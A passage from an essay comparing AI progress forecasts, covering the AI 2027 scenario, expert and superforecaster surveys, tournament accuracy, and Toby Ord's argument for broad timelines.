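Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the 17% came mainly from revising their estimate of the starting point. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that they had expected uplift to rise from 1.2x to 1.5x, and now think it rose from 1.05x to 1.25x. Measured from the original starting point of 1.2x, uplift has risen by 0.05, which is 17% of the expected 0.3. Measured from the revised starting point, it has risen by 0.2, which is two thirds of the expected 0.3. Newman accepted the point and corrected his article.

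They also told him that revenue was ahead of the scenario. He agreed that revenue matters, but said that about $60 billion a year for OpenAI and Anthropic together was enormous for such a young technology and still tiny for AI as capable as the benchmark scores imply.

A commenter on Newman's article raised a more basic problem. *AI 2027* tells two stories, one in which AI improves fairly steadily until early 2027 and another in which everything changes within months. Predicting the first correctly doesn't show that the second will happen. If events moved at half the scenario's pace, its ending would move only to late 2030, and they would have to average about 14% of that pace for it to slip to 2045. But people who expect automation in the 2040s think something will interrupt the second story, not that it will happen slowly.

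METR's report on Anthropic was the first strong evidence about the second story. Based on the report, the group estimated that AI-driven acceleration was faster than the scenario had projected, which the August model had not foreseen. On this point, the 2025 scenario did better than the more careful model that replaced it.

### What panels and surveys expected

Larger groups can reduce the influence of any one forecaster's enthusiasm. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a small pilot, run that year with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight people experienced in AI research or forecasting and ten "superforecasters", who had excellent records in forecasting competitions, estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration, in which effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.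 The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

The groups nearly agreed when they imagined AIs that outperform human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, to 20.5%. They agreed much less about what would follow. The experts' median was above 18% for each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5% for all of them. This gap remained even when they assumed a tenfold acceleration. These medians are fragile because so few people took part and their answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude.

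METR estimates a pace of 2x for Anthropic. If that measure were comparable to the pilot's, a steady 2x would fall short of the pilot's threshold. A pace that started at 2x in January 2027 and doubled every year would pass it, because it would produce more than eight years of progress in two years.

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the much larger Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI scientists, economists and other specialists, along with superforecasters and the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results from April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before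 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

Because the 2050 date is conditional, the experts' answers imply only about a 40% chance by then (80% of 50%) and an overall median in the late 2050s. Even the early end of their forecast, about a 20% chance by 2039, is late by the standards of the AI Futures Project. They were also forecasting when a majority of panelists would agree, which might be some time after the system first existed.

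A similar wording caused a dispute about an earlier LEAP result. According to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute had reported a 23% chance of a "rapid progress" scenario by 2030, but the average expert had predicted that 23% of panelists would choose that scenario as the closest match to reality. An expert would give this answer if they were certain of a 23–77 split, or if they saw a 23% chance that everybody would choose the scenario. The Institute corrected the wording after criticism from titotal and others.

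Surveys of AI researchers are larger still but less frequent. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which 2,778 researchers answered, gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. The previous year's survey had given 2060. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that such a date depends on how analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. He prefers to report a range, from a 20% chance by 2048 to an 80% chance by 2103. Surveys may also attract researchers who are optimistic about their field, a risk listed in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

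The average expected wait for AGI on the public forecasting site Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about five within five years, according to a graph Toby Ord cites in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. The forecast of about five years predates METR's November report.

### Which group came nearer

AI specialists did better than generalists on the early AI questions, though both groups expected slower progress than occurred. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. These are the probabilities the participants gave to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

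| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Treating the four questions as independent implies that the experts gave the combined outcome about 65 times the superforecasters' probability. This greatly overstates the experts' advantage, because the same advances in language models affected all four questions. Across all 38 resolved questions, including ones about energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did not beat a simple extrapolation of the trend. They also did not underestimate technological progress in general,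 since they expected far more progress on green hydrogen and carbon capture than there was.

Mathematics produced the largest errors. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026. The 339 experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) were closer, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help solve one, by 2040. A quarter of them gave 81% or more, and a quarter gave 30% or less. If the chance is the same each year, 60% over 15 years is only about 6% a year.

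Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a wider set of forecasts with what happened over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had expected the slowest progress, and experts did somewhat better. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd also underestimated progress. He forecast that the best AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, at the end of 2026, but the top score had reached 94% by September. He and most other forecasters were right that GDP and employment would not show large effects yet.

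Company leaders were the main group to forecast progress too early, though Todd thinks they were only slightly off. In his experience, what they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months. For example, Dario Amodei expected AI to write 90% of code by about September 2025, but Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research that autumn, judged that this had not happened. Applying the same range of delays to Anthropic's March 2025 forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 gives a date between early 2027 and early 2031. This is a rough guide at best, because Todd's rule comes from much shorter forecasts.

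The old ranking of specialists and superforecasters may no longer hold. In spring 2026, LEAP's superforecasters expected AI to reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2028, and its experts expected it by 2030. Both groups expected a horizon of about three and a half hours by the end of 2026, but METR measured three hours and six minutes before the survey closed.

These results are a good reason to distrust anyone who expects benchmarks to stall, but they don't show whether TED-AI will come soon. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later had predicted 2025 about equally well. Those with later dates did a little better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Short-run accuracy in the 2022 tournament also had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risks. Erdil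 and Lifland could agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about how soon such scores would lead to automation.

### Ord's case for a broad forecast

Ord concludes that most people should have broad timelines rather than early or late ones. If well-informed people still disagree after years of argument, anyone who gives a narrow range of dates must assume that those who disagree with them are very unlikely to be right. He doubts that many of us can justify that assumption, especially as the people who disagree come from different fields and know different things.

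Ord adds that the experts' forecasts are already broad. In the version he cites, Kokotajlo's most likely year for TED-AI was 2028 and his median was 2030, but his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance that it would arrive during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after and 24% later than that. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from three to 100 years away. He thinks a policymaker would understand "it could be next year or six presidential terms away" better than "four years".

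Ord's argument is about planning as much as prediction. A mayor who hears that a volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year shouldn't act as if it won't erupt. But someone who prepares only for AI milestones to arrive early will neglect work that takes a decade to produce results, such as building a research field.

The experts are less independent than a list of their names suggests. A researcher in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* reports a median for superintelligence of decades after talking to some colleagues and of single-digit years after talking to Kokotajlo. Statisticians have a simple formula for how much this matters:

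effective number of forecasters = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of forecasters and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasters provide less information than two independent ones. This strengthens Ord's conclusion, because people who influence each other can err in the same direction, and the truth may lie outside the range of their medians. For the same reason, the number of experts who hold a view is weak evidence that it is right.

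Ord's case is weaker where the experts are forecasting different things. The forecasts he collects include ones for TED-AI, for AI that could replace 99% of remote jobs, and for AI that does every task more cheaply than people. Using one definition would remove some of the spread but not all of it, since Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil gave very different medians when they answered the same question in 2023. Their distributions still overlapped a great deal, and Ord suggests that a simple average of them would be a reasonable forecast.

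New evidence should change a broad forecast, but it won't necessarily bring forecasters closer to agreement. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of TED-AI before 2029 and another gives 50%. Both then see a result that is five times as likely if TED-AI will arrive by then as if it won't. The first forecast rises to 36% and the second to 83%, so the gap between them grows from 40 points to 47. METR's report probably widened gaps in this way among people who trust it equally.

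Ord's range also needs to change. Ord gave only about a 10% chance of transformative AI within three years. In November, even Erdil gave about 20% to AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, and others gave far more. The milestones differ somewhat, but anyone who takes disagreement among peers as seriously as Ord recommends should now put more weight on the next few years. There is less reason to change the late end of the range, because METR's evidence has little bearing on the obstacles that would cause a long delay.

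### Whether people react more to fast news

Tadepalli finds the reaction to METR's report suspicious. People wrote that the results made them feel physically ill. He thinks forecasters are quicker to move their dates earlier after news of fast progress than to move them later after news of slow progress.

An unbiased forecaster can make rare large moves in one direction and frequent small ones in the other, so a difference in size wouldn't prove bias. For example, a forecaster might give a 20% chance of a SAR by some date and see a 10% chance of dramatic news that would raise her estimate to 65%. If the news doesn't come, she should lower her estimate only to 15%, because 10% of 65 plus 90% of 15 is 20. Failing to make the small moves would be a sign of bias.

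The AI Futures Project has revised its dates in both directions, with Kokotajlo's moving later through 2025 and earlier through 2026. The group reminded readers in the subtitle of its April update that it had promised to do this. However, several of the later dates in 2025 came from corrections to the model rather than news of slow AI progress, so they are weaker evidence of even-handedness than they look.

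In August 2025, Greenblatt lowered his probability of full automation of AI research before 2028. METR's time horizon was doubling every 135 days that year, compared with about 210 historically, but it was still short of the eight hours he had thought plausible by then. When AI did better in 2026, he raised his probability and said where he had been wrong. He had expected time horizons on easily checked software tasks to be about four times those on METR's tasks, and Redwood Research put the figure at around 20 times.

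If anything, these two forecasters overreacted to news of slow progress in 2025, since they moved to later dates shortly before progress sped up. By contrast, the dates from surveys and Metaculus have repeatedly moved earlier, and forecasters who expect to keep revising in one direction should make the whole revision at once. Tadepalli could still be right about November, when many people changed their forecasts within days based on evidence they could only partly see.
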